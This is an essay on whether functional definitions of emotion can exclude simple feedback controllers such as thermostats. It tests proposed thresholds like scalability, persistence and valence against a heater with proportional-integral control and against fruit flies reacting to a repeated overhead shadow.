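# Thresholds proposed to separate emotions from simple feedback control

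## Why a simple definition of emotion lets the thermostat in

A functional definition identifies an emotion by its causes and effects inside a system, regardless of what the system is made of or whether it feels anything. Fear, for example, is roughly the state that danger causes and that makes an animal freeze, hide or run. Such definitions suit people who study animals, because a fly cannot report how it feels, but an observer can record what startles it and what it does next. But a household thermostat also has an internal state that depends on the room temperature it controls and that adjusts what it does, so it has an emotion under any definition that requires nothing more.

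Theorists who want to keep the functional definition but exclude the thermostat add a threshold, which is a further condition that a state must meet to count as an emotion. Of the many they have proposed, some require the state to outlast its cause, others require it to come in degrees or to affect behaviour in unrelated situations, and others require consciousness. These conditions determine which animals and machines have emotions, so it matters whether theorists have an independent reason for each one or chose it because it includes animals and excludes household appliances.

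### Emotion, feeling, mood and reflex

In ordinary English "emotion" and "feeling" are near synonyms, but much of the scientific literature distinguishes them. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion, such as what it is like to be afraid. The emotion is the underlying state, which also speeds up the heart and drives actions such as running away. The neuroscientists Anderson and Adolphs cite some evidence in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (2014) that people can have emotions without being aware of them, which would be impossible if the two words meant the same thing.

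Moods last longer than emotions and often have no obvious trigger; someone can be irritable for a week about nothing. In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, Adolphs and Andler (2018) classify spontaneous moods as unclear cases of emotion, because a mood may lack some of the features they expect of an emotion and its adaptive role is hard to state.

Reflexes are simpler than either. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, with one kind of input producing one kind of output after a brief, fixed interval. On Adolphs and Andler's account, a reflex can be explained without any internal state. Deliberate action has no preset limit on its inputs, its outputs or how long it takes. They place emotions between reflexes and deliberate action and call this intermediate condition "semiflexibility". For example, a few kinds of stimulus trigger fear innately, learning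 adds many more, and the fear then favours a limited range of responses for a limited time.

### Defining a state by what it does

Functional definitions of emotion come from functionalism, a position in the philosophy of mind. *Functionalism and the argument from conceivability* (1985) describes it as the view that types of mental state, including emotions, are defined by their causal relations to sensory stimulation, other internal states and behaviour, so physically very different things can be in the same type of state. In *What is An Emotion?* (2019), a dialogue by Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett, Adolphs points out, by comparison, that people call a mechanical blood pump an artificial heart because it does what a heart does.

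Adolphs and Andler give the fullest defence of applying this to emotion, starting with a thought experiment. Aliens who are good at science but have no concept of conscious experience land on Earth. They can explain some animal movements from the stimulus alone. To explain the rest, they must posit latent variables, which are states inferred from their causes and effects rather than observed directly. A simple table of stimuli and responses could not explain these movements, because many different stimuli lead to the same state and the same state leads to many different behaviours. Adolphs and Andler think one class of these latent variables would roughly match what humans call emotions.

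Adolphs and Andler bracket the feelings that most people would start from, setting them aside for now without denying that they exist or matter. They give two reasons. First, feelings do not distinguish emotions from similar states. Pain and hunger also feel good or bad and drive behaviour, and it is hard to say what quality of experience makes fear an emotion and hunger something else. A theorist who appeals to the circumstances that accompany the feeling is using those circumstances, rather than the feeling, to make the distinction. Second, verbal report is the only measure of feelings that researchers agree on, so a science that begins with feelings would exclude infants, people with aphasia and every other species.

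Adolphs and Andler also object to starting from the brain. They borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A dermatologist may be unable to tell sunburn from a chemical burn by inspecting the skin, because a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it. Similarly, a brain state is fear because of what causes it and what it does. An octopus or a robot with quite different hardware could then be afraid too, and they say explicitly that robot emotions are possible in principle.

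Adolphs and Andler present their view as a method of investigation and decline to define emotion. The simple definition that admits the thermostat is cruder than anything they assert, but it is roughly what remains of their view without the accompanying list of features. How serious an objection the thermostat is to such a definition depends on a distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy between functional definitions that analyse the ordinary meaning of words and those that may draw on scientific findings. Nobody applies the word "emotion" to a thermostat, so an analysis of ordinary meaning that includes one is wrong. A scientific definition has more freedom to depart from ordinary usage, as when zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish. Adolphs and Andler eventually want a scientific definition, so they cannot dismiss the thermostat just because it sounds odd to say that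 one has emotions.

### From an error signal to an emotion

An on-off thermostat is a simple case of feedback control, which means adjusting an output according to the error, the difference between a measured value and a set point. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and someone chooses the set point on a dial. A comparator subtracts the set point from the measured temperature, and a switch turns the furnace on or off according to the result. *The Mind in the Wheel*, a blog series by Slime Mold Time Mold that treats the mind as a set of control systems, gives an example in which the dial is set to 72 °F and the sensor reads 68 °F, so the error is −4 °F and the furnace comes on. The furnace goes off when the error reaches zero, and the cycle starts again when heat escapes, for example through an open door.

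In many older thermostats, the sensor is a coil of brass and steel that expands as it warms. If someone ties a string around the coil so that it always reads 60 °F, the furnace keeps running however hot the house becomes. This happens because the furnace responds to the error inside the thermostat, and so responds to the room only as long as the sensor works. The error is a real intermediate between the room and the furnace, the sort of thing the aliens would have to infer.

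With that in place the argument takes four steps.

1. An emotion is an internal state that arises from something that matters to a system and that adjusts the system's behaviour.
2. The temperature of the room matters to a thermostat, in the sense that keeping it near the set point is what the thermostat is for.
3. The error signal is an internal state that arises from the temperature of the room and that adjusts the thermostat's behaviour, by switching the furnace.
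4. So a thermostat in a cold room has an emotion.

The argument is valid, so anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to give up a premise, and the third is plain engineering.

One can object that the thermostat fails the second condition, because the temperature matters to the people in the house and nothing matters to the thermostat. But a functionalist has to define mattering without mentioning feelings, and the obvious definitions include the thermostat. Adolphs and Andler hold that a state has a function only because of a history of evolution, learning or engineering. They therefore deny emotions to a molecule-by-molecule duplicate of a person that came into existence a moment ago. In a comment on their article, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino replied that aliens who want to explain present behaviour have no use for history and should look at what a state does now. The thermostat's error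 signal has a function on both views, since engineers designed it to control the furnace and it does so now.

In her 2019 exchange with Adolphs, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett makes the more radical objection that functions are inferences made by observers. A lung specialist, for example, may say that the heart's function is to bring oxygen to the tissues, and a coffee-maker can serve as a stand for cookbooks. Adolphs answers that a thing can have several functions without their being arbitrary, and that evolution or design settles which ones are relevant. Even if Barrett is right, her objection does not separate the thermostat from the frightened rat, because on her view people read a purpose into both.

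That leaves the first premise, the definition. Theorists who model emotion have independently run into its consequences. Petersen (2004), in the short symposium paper *Functions, Creatures, Learning, Emotion*, defines a creature as anything with at least one function that it performs autonomously, using only its own sub-functions. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature through an internal link between a coil and a heater switch, so it counts as a creature and, loosely speaking, "wants" a certain temperature. Petersen welcomes this result because he likes a definition that does not discriminate against machines and that allows for very small amounts of intelligence.

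Yet Petersen does not attribute emotions to the thermostat. He defines an emotion as a report of how well a creature's belief-like states match its desire-like states, which the creature uses to learn. A thermostat's error is similar, since it also measures the gap between how things are and how they are supposed to be, but it changes only what the furnace does. When a mouse learns a maze, the mismatch changes the mouse's own dispositions. This difference may be narrower than Petersen needs. Slime Mold Time Mold notes that a thermostat could use machine learning to find out which outputs best reduce its error, and such a thermostat would seem to pass Petersen's threshold.

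The same difficulty arises inside the body. *Cognition and Emotion* (2010), a review that draws on dynamical systems theory, treats emotional control as a specialized form of homeostatic control, which keeps bodily conditions steady. Countless homeostatic processes run at every moment and very few involve emotion, so a further criterion is needed to distinguish those that do. The review discusses the proposal that emotional processes have a genetically determined preferred level of activation and interact with one another within the homeostatic system.

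### Three ways to respond

One response is to accept that thermostats have emotions. Slime Mold Time Mold comes closest to this by defining an emotion as "the error signal in a behavioral biological control system". Its main example is thirst. The brain compares the concentration of the blood plasma with a reference value, in humans around 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram, and the difference is thirst, which drinking reduces to zero. Likewise, fear is the excess of estimated danger over acceptable danger, and shame is probably the error when social status falls too low. This is the most inclusive definition, but it still sets thresholds. The word "behavioral" excludes the body's regulation of copper in the blood, which involves no outward behaviour and so has no accompanying emotion. The word "biological" excludes actual thermostats, a restriction that is hard to justify on the definition's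 own terms because the whole exposition rests on thirst working just like a thermostat.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback*, rejects the claim that emotions are error signals, citing happiness, which is an emotion but obviously not a homeostatic error. That is a good reason to doubt that all emotions are error signals, but it doesn't show that no error signal is an emotion. The thermostat argument requires only that at least one error signal is an emotion.

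One can also define emotions by feelings rather than function. *Rethinking the Principles of Emotion Taxonomy* (2019) takes this direction because a purely functional classification would require experimenters to choose their stimuli by functional principles alone, which seems implausible or even impossible. On this view, human feelings end up determining how science classifies emotions. *Functionalism and the Emotions* defends the functional approach against this objection and two others, that it is inherently teleological and that it is unfalsifiable. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who speaks of survival circuits where others speak of fear in rats, has even suggested that science drop the word "emotion". Defining emotions by feelings excludes the thermostat, because hardly anyone believes that it feels cold. But it also means nobody can say whether a fly or a rat has emotions without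 a way to detect feelings that doesn't rely on asking the subject.

The remaining option is to keep the functional definition and add conditions. *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025), for example, lists eight architectural components that any emotion-like controller must have. An unmet need generates urgency and a positive or negative signal. When the present situation resembles a past episode, the emotional tag stored with that episode supplies a second signal. The two signals combine and bias the choice among general policies such as "approach" or "flee", and a further step turns the chosen policy into particular actions. The system then evaluates the outcome and stores the episode. Borotschnig explicitly excludes controllers that lack these components, however complex they are, and programs that merely have a variable named "fear". A thermostat has something like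 the unmet need, but its error operates the switch directly, with no memory and no choice of policy in between. Borotschnig offers the list as a minimum and concedes that some readers will find it too thin to count as emotion.

### Central states and the four primitives

The most influential set of conditions is older and looser. Anderson and Adolphs wanted criteria that would work for animals without readable facial expressions or an amygdala, the brain structure that much research on mammalian fear focuses on. They first classify an emotion as a central state, an internal state distinct from stimulus and response that causes several responses at once. A threat produces the state, which then produces flight, a racing heart, stress hormones and, in humans, the feeling of fear, all in parallel. William James held instead that the feeling of fear follows from running away. Many current psychologists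 count the bodily changes and the behaviour as parts of the emotion, while Anderson and Adolphs treat them as effects of the emotion and evidence for it.

They also propose testing for a central state by disturbing it, which should change several of its outputs together. Their example is the fruit fly's daily clock. Mutations in the clock's core genes shift many bodily rhythms in parallel, whereas a mutation in a single output shifts only that output. Nobody thinks the clock is an emotion, so being a central state is not enough to make something one. Requiring a central state would also fail to exclude some thermostats. If a thermostat's relay controls a furnace, a pump and a warning lamp, disturbing the relay's coil affects all three at once.

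To separate emotions from simple feedback control, Anderson and Adolphs therefore rely on four main "emotion primitives", general properties that they expect emotion states to have in any species.

Scalability means that the state comes in degrees and that its effects change with its intensity. A more intense state can produce a different kind of behavior. A prey animal may freeze while a predator is at a distance and flee when it comes near, and an octopus switches from camouflage to squirting ink.

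Valence is whether a state is positive or negative, which in the simplest animals appears as approach or avoidance. Anderson and Adolphs connect it with Darwin's observation that opposite emotions tend to produce opposite movements. For example, a male fruit fly raises both wings to threaten a rival and holds one out sideways to court a female. They acknowledge that movement and valence don't always match. In humans, fear widens the eyes and nostrils and disgust narrows them, but both emotions are negative.

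Persistence means that the state or its effects outlast the stimulus. Blood pressure and stress hormones, for example, can stay high for many minutes after a threat has gone. Anderson and Adolphs suggest that persistence may arise because nervous systems produce graded states by adding up signals over time. Heaters with integral control also do this, so persistence may not separate emotions from simple feedback control.

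Generalization means that a state that arises in one context affects responses in another, and that different stimuli can cause the same state. Darwin's example is the adult cat that kneads a soft blanket. Kneading helps a kitten get milk but does nothing for a cat on a blanket. Presumably both situations produce the same pleasure, which causes the kneading. Under the same heading, Anderson and Adolphs discuss pleiotropy, better known as global modulation, in which one state affects behaviour, hormones, attention and memory. This is a separate requirement, because a state could carry over from one situation to another while changing only one of these.

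The contrast throughout is with simple stimulus-response reflexes. An insect's jump at a shadow is not, by itself, evidence of an emotion. If the insect stays agitated and treats the next, unrelated event differently, Anderson and Adolphs would look for an internal state. They speak of "some or all" of the properties rather than requiring every one. Adolphs and Andler give a longer list and say that an emotion should show most of its features. They compiled the list by asking what clear examples of emotions have in common. Scarantino calls the results folk-psychological platitudes. The procedure is a sensible way to start, but a list compiled from animals and people will naturally fit them.

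Anderson and Adolphs consider the view that insects are little robots, bundles of reflexes connected by feedback loops. They answer that a robot without a central emotion state lacks emotions by definition, and that an insect that has such a state is not a robot. This answer is fair, but they assume that the primitives exclude feedback loops, which needs to be tested by examining feedback loops.

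Researchers from other traditions propose different conditions. The psychologist Klaus Scherer describes an emotion as an episode in which evaluation, body and behaviour change in a coordinated way. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, argued in 1967 that a system with several goals and limited resources needs a way to interrupt what it is doing. Adolphs and Andler adopt this idea and illustrate it with an antelope that stops grazing when it sees a lion. LeDoux reserves words such as "fear" for conscious experience.

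| Threshold | What it requires | Main proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | The state comes in degrees, and its effects change with its intensity | Anderson and Adolphs |
| Valence | The state has a positive or negative character, usually read from approach or avoidance | Anderson and Adolphs |
| Persistence | The state or its effects outlast the stimulus | Anderson and Adolphs |
| Generalization | The state carries over to other contexts, and different stimuli can cause it | Anderson and Adolphs |
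| Global modulation | One state changes several processes at once, such as attention, learning, memory and choice | Anderson and Adolphs, as pleiotropy |
| Synchronization | Appraisal, bodily response, expression, action tendency and feeling change together | Scherer |
| Goal competition | Several goals compete for limited time, attention or energy, and the system must set priorities | Simon |
| Conscious awareness | The system consciously experiences the state | LeDoux |
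| Learning | The system uses the state as feedback to change its own dispositions | Petersen |
| Preferred activation | The process has a genetically determined preferred level of activity and interacts with others like it | *Cognition and Emotion* |
| Needs plus memory | Present needs and emotionally tagged memories jointly bias the choice of policy | Borotschnig |

A threshold is principled if it marks a distinction in how systems work that someone would have reason to draw even with no opinion about whether flies or thermostats have emotions. It is gerrymandered if its only justification is that it gives the answers its author wanted.

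## A heater with proportional and integral control

An on-off thermostat does the same thing whether the room is one degree too cold or ten, and it keeps no record of how long the room has been cold. Engineers have standard remedies for both shortcomings, which they adopted to keep temperatures steady, with no thought of emotion. The improved heater makes a good test of the emotion primitives, because its whole mechanism fits on one line:

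u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt

Here u is the heater's power as a fraction of its maximum, and e is the error, the set point minus the measured temperature. The error is therefore positive when the room is below the set point. It was negative for the thermostat described earlier, where the error was the measured temperature minus the set point.

The term Kp·e is proportional control. It depends only on the current error, and the constant Kp sets how much power each degree of error produces. The term Ki·∫e dt is integral control. The integral is a running total of the error over time, in degree-minutes, and the constant Ki sets how much power each degree-minute produces. A room that is three degrees too cold for 10 minutes adds 30 degree-minutes to the total, and so does a room that is one degree too cold for 30 minutes.

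Integral control corrects the steady error that proportional control can leave. Suppose the set point is 20°C, and on a cold day a room needs 0.3 of full power to stay at 17°C. If Kp is 0.1 per °C, a heater with only proportional control produces exactly 0.3 of full power at 17°C, so the room stays three degrees too cold until the weather changes. With integral control, the total keeps growing while any error remains, and the power grows with it until the room reaches 20°C. The error is then zero, and the stored total alone keeps the heater at the power the room needs.

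### Ten minutes with the window open

On a mild day, the room stays at 20°C without heating and the total is zero. Let Kp be 0.1 per °C and Ki be 0.02 per °C·minute. Someone opens a window, and a cold wind holds the room at 17°C for 10 minutes whatever the heater does. The error is 3°C, so the proportional term is 0.3 of full power. The heater's response is graded, so if the wind held the room at 14°C, the error would be 6°C and the proportional term would be 0.6.

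Meanwhile the integral term grows by 0.06 of full power every minute. After 10 minutes the accumulated error is 30 °C·minutes and the integral term has reached 0.6, so the total power has risen from 0.3 to 0.9 while the temperature has not changed. A table that paired each temperature with an amount of power could not describe this heater. Adolphs and Andler's alien scientists would have to infer, correctly, that there is a hidden variable.

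Then someone shuts the window and the room returns to 20°C. The error and the proportional term are now zero, but the integral term still contributes 0.6 of full power (ignoring the recovery period, which would add a little more to the total), so the heater keeps heating a room that is already at its set point. The total starts to fall only when the room becomes too warm and the error turns negative. If the room then sits at 21°C, the total takes 30 minutes to return to zero. The proportional term subtracts 0.1 of full power during that time, so the heater stops after 25 minutes, even though the cold lasted only 10.

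Engineers call this build-up integral windup and regard it as a fault. They often cap the total, or stop adding to it while the heater cannot bring the temperature under control. But the same total that causes the overshoot on a mild day keeps the room at 20°C on a cold day. Its persistence can therefore be useful, just as it can be useful for a heart to keep racing after a threat has gone, since the threat may return. Persistence in animals is not always useful, however. Anderson and Adolphs include human anxiety and depression among their examples of it, and both can continue long after they do any good.

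### A store that leaks

The heater's total falls only when an opposite error cancels it. Fear is different, since a frightened animal usually calms down with time and needs no surplus of safety to offset the danger. A leaky integrator, which adds up its inputs and loses its content at a steady rate, is a better model:

dx/dt = −x/τ + s(t)

The variable x is the amount in the store, s(t) is the input at time t, and τ is the time constant, which determines how slowly the store drains. Because the rate of loss is x/τ, the store drains faster when it is full than when it is nearly empty. With no input, x falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value after τ, and to about 37 per cent of that after another τ. A capacitor discharging through a resistor behaves the same way.

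Suppose that n pulses arrive so quickly that almost nothing leaks out between them, and that each adds 1 to the store. Just after the last pulse x equals n, and a time t later it equals n·exp(−t/τ). Setting this equal to a threshold θ and solving for t gives

t = τ·ln(n/θ)

If a response continues for as long as x is above θ, this is how long it lasts after the pulses end. With τ = 60 seconds and θ = 1, it lasts 66 seconds after three pulses and 97 seconds after five. These constants are illustrative, but whatever their values, doubling the number of pulses adds τ·ln 2 to the duration, which here is about 42 seconds. If three pulses come 30 seconds apart, some of the store leaks away between them, and the response lasts only about 41 seconds after the last pulse. A leaky integrator also fits data on how fruit flies behave after a shadow has passed over them.

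A heater can also have a leaky store. The accumulated demand for heat then fades without any overshoot, but the heater is somewhat less accurate, because on a cold day a small error has to remain to replace what leaks away. So a very simple mechanism can produce persistence that builds up with repeated stimulation and fades by itself.

Anderson and Adolphs link persistence to graded states through the same mechanism. When an animal meets a predator, the sum of its sensory signals could help it decide what to do, raise its general arousal, or both. Many neural circuits that add up signals rely on self-sustaining activity, which may continue after the signals stop. Persistence could therefore be "a natural consequence of the neural coding mechanisms that underlie scalability".

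They limit this claim to some forms of persistence, and the heater shows why they were right to do so. A response can be graded without being persistent, as in proportional control, or the reverse, as with a light switch. But when one integrator produces both properties, they are not two independent pieces of evidence. An experimenter who finds that an insect's agitation grows with repeated stimulation and then outlasts it may have found one accumulating variable, like the heater's. To learn more, the experimenter would have to look for a property that accumulation doesn't produce.

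### How the heater scores

The table compares three devices on the four primitives. It divides generalization into its two parts and adds global modulation.

| Property | On-off thermostat | Proportional control | Proportional and integral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Valence | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Persistence | No | No | Yes |
| Generalization: different stimuli cause the same state | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially |
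| Generalization: the state carries over to other contexts | No | No | No |
| Global modulation | No | No | No |

More error only makes the heater produce more heat, whereas a prey animal switches from freezing to flight as a predator comes closer. Someone might therefore dispute the heater's pass on scalability, but a switch of this kind is easy to build. One of the thermostats that Slime Mold Time Mold describes has three furnace settings and an air conditioner, and a relay could start a fan whenever the heater's power exceeds 0.8 of its maximum.

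Different stimuli cause the same state in all three devices because each has only one sensor. An open door, a cold night and ice cream on the floor all reach the heater as a lower temperature. Generalization also requires the state to carry over to another context, which is harder. After the window has been open, a one-degree drop produces 0.7 of full power instead of 0.1, so an earlier event has changed the response to a later one. But both events are changes in temperature, the only thing this heater responds to, so the state never carries over to another context.

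Valence is doubtful because the obvious candidate, the sign of the error, only distinguishes too cold from too hot, and both are bad. The size of the error gives how bad the condition is, so the heater's best possible condition is an error of zero, which is neutral. The sign does separate opposite conditions that call for opposite actions. With an air conditioner attached, a positive error produces heating and a negative one produces cooling, much as opposed muscles bend and straighten a limb, which Anderson and Adolphs, following Darwin, take as the simplest case of opposite actions.

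The same gap appears in Slime Mold Time Mold's theory that emotions are error signals. It treats feeling hot and feeling cold as the errors of two separate control systems, both unpleasant, and it has no error that feels good. It excludes happiness from the emotions and defines it as what happens when a control system corrects an error. On this account, positive valence depends on how the error changes. Large, rapid corrections produce more happiness than small or slow ones, which is why a glass of iced water is more pleasant drunk all at once than sipped over an hour.

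### The rate of progress

Controllers often respond to that change too. Derivative control adds a third term, Kd·de/dt, where de/dt is the rate at which the error is changing. Suppose Kd is 0.2 minutes per °C and the room is at 19°C, warming by 0.5°C per minute. The proportional term contributes 0.1 of full power for the error of 1°C. The error is shrinking by 0.5°C per minute, so the derivative term contributes −0.1 and cancels the proportional term. The heater's power drops before the room reaches the set point, which reduces the overshoot.

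In 1990, the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier published a theory that bases affect, meaning positive or negative feeling, on a rate of change. In their theory, one feedback loop guides action by reducing the discrepancy between a person's situation and a goal. A second loop runs alongside it and monitors progress by comparing the rate at which the discrepancy is shrinking with a reference value, the rate that the person wants or finds acceptable. The person experiences the error in this second loop as affect. Progress faster than the reference rate feels good, slower progress feels bad, and progress at the reference rate is neutral.

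Distance from a goal therefore does not by itself determine how someone feels. A student with most of a thesis left to write may be cheerful because the chapters are coming quickly, while another who has nearly finished may be miserable because the last chapter is stuck. According to the theory, negative affect prompts more effort, and positive affect lets a person ease off and attend to something else. In later work, Carver and Scheier distinguished loops that move a person toward a goal from loops that move a person away from a threat. Success at approach brings eagerness or elation and failure brings frustration or sadness, while success at avoidance brings relief and failure brings fear.

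Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, also define valence as a rate, but in a more abstract setting. According to the free-energy principle, living things act and learn to minimize a quantity called free energy. Under simplifying assumptions, this means minimizing prediction error, the gap between the sensations an agent predicts and the ones it receives. Valence is the negative of free energy's rate of change, so it is positive when free energy falls and negative when free energy rises. They also use the acceleration of free energy to distinguish particular emotions. Fear is a rise that is speeding up, unhappiness a rise that is slowing down, hope a fall that is speeding up, and happiness a fall that is slowing down. Relief and disappointment occur when the direction reverses.

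These definitions apply to the heater with little adjustment. The free-energy principle replaces desired states with expected ones, so the set point can serve as the predicted temperature and the size of the error can stand in for free energy. When the window opens, the room cools faster and faster (fear) and then levels off (unhappiness). When the window closes, the room begins to warm (relief), and the warming first speeds up (hope) and then slows down as the temperature approaches 20°C (happiness). Joffily and Coricelli do not propose that such a heater has emotions. In their model, negative valence raises the rate at which an agent learns about the causes of its sensations and positive valence lowers it, and this heater does not learn. The example shows that the pattern of rises and falls is too common to distinguish emotions on its own.

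The theories give different results for the ten minutes at 17°C. The error is large but steady, so its valence is neutral under Joffily and Coricelli's definition. Under Carver and Scheier's theory, the signal is negative because making no progress towards the goal falls short of any positive reference rate. This result seems better, since a person stuck in a cold room is uncomfortable even though the room is getting no colder. Under Slime Mold Time Mold's theory, the 3°C error is itself the emotion, whether or not it is changing.

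### Would a monitoring loop be a better threshold?

A monitoring loop has some advantages over scalability and persistence as a threshold for emotion. It supplies a positive and a negative direction, which the error signal in an ordinary heater doesn't. It also separates systems that measure only what they control from systems that also measure how well their control is working, a distinction an engineer with no views on animal minds would recognize. The plain heater fails the test, and so does a heater with derivative control, because it measures a rate but doesn't compare it with a standard.

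However, a slightly more complicated heater would meet this condition. Suppose its monitoring loop has a reference rate of 0.2°C per minute. If the room warms by only 0.1°C per minute, the loop detects a shortfall of 0.1 and raises Kp, so that each degree of error produces more power. If the room warms by 0.3°C per minute, the loop lowers Kp. Carver and Scheier point out that control engineers often pair loops so that devices respond quickly without overshooting. Anyone who added this condition to exclude appliances would therefore need another to exclude those with a second loop.

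The condition might also exclude animals that the emotion primitives are meant to include. An insect that stays agitated after a shadow has passed might have a leaky integrator and no means of measuring its own progress, which would be hard to determine from records of its movements alone. The upgraded heater would then count as having an emotion and the insect would not. This doesn't prove the condition wrong, and a threshold with unexpected results is at least unlikely to have been chosen to fit a preferred answer. But Carver and Scheier designed their theory to explain why people's feelings are good or bad, not to decide which systems have emotions. They took it for granted that people have feelings, whereas a heater could have the monitoring loop's error signal and feel nothing.

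### Other reasons to exclude the heater

Control systems normally get their set points from elsewhere. When a cold person turns up the dial, as Slime Mold Time Mold observes, one control system is acting on the world by changing the set point of another. The same thing happens inside a person. Deciding to pick up a glass sets a target position for the hand, which the systems that move the hand then follow. Many people will still object, as with the thermostat, that nothing matters to the heater because its goal is ours, but the same reasoning would exclude much of the nervous system.

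A defender of the objection can reply that the hand belongs to an organism that will die if enough of its control systems fail, while a cold room does the heater no harm. This difference is real, but it does not hold for every appliance. Many boilers have a frost-protection circuit that fires the burner when the water inside nears freezing, because ice would burst the pipes. An engineer chose that set point, but it protects the boiler. None of the four primitives requires that a system be alive for its interests to count, so a theorist who relies on that condition should add it to the list and defend it.

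One might also deny that the heater has a central state. Anderson and Adolphs explain "central" by reference to the central nervous system, which a heater lacks. But they can't mean this as a strict requirement, because they also allow that someone may one day build approximations to central emotion states in a computer. That leaves their functional description, and the accumulated error meets most of it. It is distinct from the stimulus, since it can be 30 °C·minutes while the room is at 20 °C. It is also distinct from the response, since the same accumulated error can accompany different amounts of power, depending on the current error.

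The accumulated error also passes the intervention test that Anderson and Adolphs recommend for brain states. If a technician sets the total to 30 °C·minutes in a room where nobody has opened a window, the heater starts at 0.6 of full power. If the technician clears the total after a real cold spell, the heater stops. Anderson and Adolphs cite an experiment in which artificially activating certain neurons for a short time made male fruit flies produce courtship song for minutes. The heater falls short only because it has a single response, and connecting other devices to the same total would add more responses.

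A better reason for excluding the heater is that its memory is used to control only one variable. The accumulated error concerns temperature and changes only the heating, whereas a frightened animal may stop eating, attend to faint noises and avoid a place where nothing bad has happened. The heater therefore clearly fails on generalization across contexts and on global modulation. But this reason doesn't support the other primitives, since the heater would still be excluded if scalability and persistence were dropped from the list.

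A whole-house controller could meet this threshold by using the same accumulated error of 30 °C·minutes to close the blinds, delay the dishwasher so that more electricity is available for heating, and check the window sensors more often. Each addition takes a few lines of code, and any variable that two processes share will carry effects from one to the other. To exclude such a controller, a theorist would have to specify how many processes the state must affect, how different they must be, and whether the changes must help the system deal with whatever caused the state.

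## Fruit flies under a passing shadow

An insect that stays agitated after a threat might pass the tests that the heater fails, because its agitation could affect more than one activity. In *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State*, Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) looked for such a state in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. They worked in the laboratory of David Anderson, who had proposed the list of emotion primitives with Adolphs a year earlier, and their experiments follow it closely.

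The researchers chose an overhead threat because many animals defend themselves against things that pass above them. They put flies in an enclosed arena and repeatedly moved a dark paddle over it while software tracked the flies' movements. An internal state, unlike a reflex, could build up from one shadow to the next and fade slowly after the last.

The flies walked faster and hopped more after repeated shadows, and occasionally froze. Speed and hopping increased with the number and frequency of shadows, and the flies remained more active for some time afterwards. In one of the team's videos, a fly jumps as the shadow passes, holds its wings and legs still for about five seconds, and then suddenly escapes. The shadow is no longer overhead by then, so something inside the fly must link the shadow to the escape, although a simple timer could do that.

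The team then repeated the test with hungry flies gathered on a patch of food. The shadow drove them off, and they ran around the arena for several seconds before returning. After more shadows, they took longer to return. Gibson and colleagues consider the delay a sign of a defensive state that decays slowly. The table lists each observation, the primitive the team connects it to, and a more modest explanation.

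| Observation | Primitive | A more modest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and hopping increase with the number of shadows | Scalability | Each shadow adds to one accumulating variable |
| Flies stay agitated after the last shadow | Persistence | The same variable drains slowly |
| Flies leave their food | Valence (negative) | A running fly leaves whatever it is standing on |
| The shadow also disrupts feeding | Generalization to another context | A fly cannot run and feed at the same time |
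| Flies return later after more shadows | Scalability and persistence | A fuller store takes longer to drain |

An article from Caltech, where most of the team worked, adds that generalization also means different stimuli can cause the same state. For example, someone who has just heard a gunshot may also jump when a car backfires. The article attributes this property to the flies too, but all the results above come from one kind of threat, so they cannot show it.

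### What the fitted model explains

Gibson and colleagues could reproduce the flies' responses with a leaky integrator, the draining store described earlier. This model accounts for the effect of the number of shadows, and also for the effect of their frequency. Suppose that shadows come at a fixed interval T and that each adds 1 to the store. Between shadows the store keeps a fraction exp(−T/τ) of its content, so its level just after each shadow settles at

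x = 1/(1 − exp(−T/τ))

With the illustrative time constant of 60 seconds used earlier, shadows every 5 seconds eventually fill the store to 12.5. Shadows every minute fill it only to 1.6, and shadows every five minutes barely raise it above 1, because almost all of it leaks away between shadows. A fly with such a store would therefore be agitated according to the recent rate of threats, which is useful for a small animal to track.

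The fit is good evidence against a pure reflex, but it doesn't identify the variable, because a heater with a leaky store obeys the same equation. The findings do suggest a response richer than "a robotic-like avoidance reflex", as Anderson told Caltech, but the heater's power output after someone shuts a window would suggest the same about the heater.

The published abstract cautiously describes the state as "possibly analogous to fear in mammals". Gibson told Caltech that the work can address mechanisms and functional properties, but "we cannot get at the question of whether or not flies have feelings". He added that a fly's brain and evolutionary history are so different from a person's that its emotions, if it has any, probably differ from human ones. The claim to assess is therefore that flies have a functional state with the four primitives.

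### Does the state reach beyond running?

The evidence for a difference between the fly and the heater is the effect on feeding, since scalability and persistence do not separate them. A state that makes a fly run in an empty arena and also keeps a hungry fly from eating seems to affect two activities.

However, the shadow may directly affect only one behavior, running. If wet clothes are hanging in the heater's room, the heat left over from a cold spell dries them faster, but this doesn't mean the heater's state has generalized to laundry, because the heater has only produced heat. Similarly, a fly that runs will leave its food even if the shadow has no direct effect on its appetite. The delay before it returns would be stronger evidence of generalization if the fly stayed away after it had calmed down. According to Caltech, the flies run around until their arousal decays and then return,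 as they would if the shadow affected only their running.

The same doubt applies to valence, since a fly that runs in a random direction also leaves the food. To show that the state is negative, an experimenter needs a measure of where the fly goes or what it avoids that doesn't depend on its speed.

Arousal is therefore the most serious rival description. It is a general readiness to move and respond, and it can accompany good events as well as bad ones. Gibson and colleagues call the state "defensive arousal". Their data on speed and hopping support calling it arousal well, but they need the food experiment to support calling it defensive.

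Sensitization is an increase in an animal's response to a stimulus after earlier exposure to that stimulus or another strong one. It could explain why later shadows have more effect than earlier ones. It explains less well why a fly keeps running when no further shadow comes, since there is no new stimulus to overreact to. The word also describes a pattern in the responses without identifying its cause, so a central state might be what sensitizes the fly. Sensitization is a sufficient description if only the escape from shadows becomes stronger, but not if the fly also treats smells, food and other flies differently, as would be expected of a central state.

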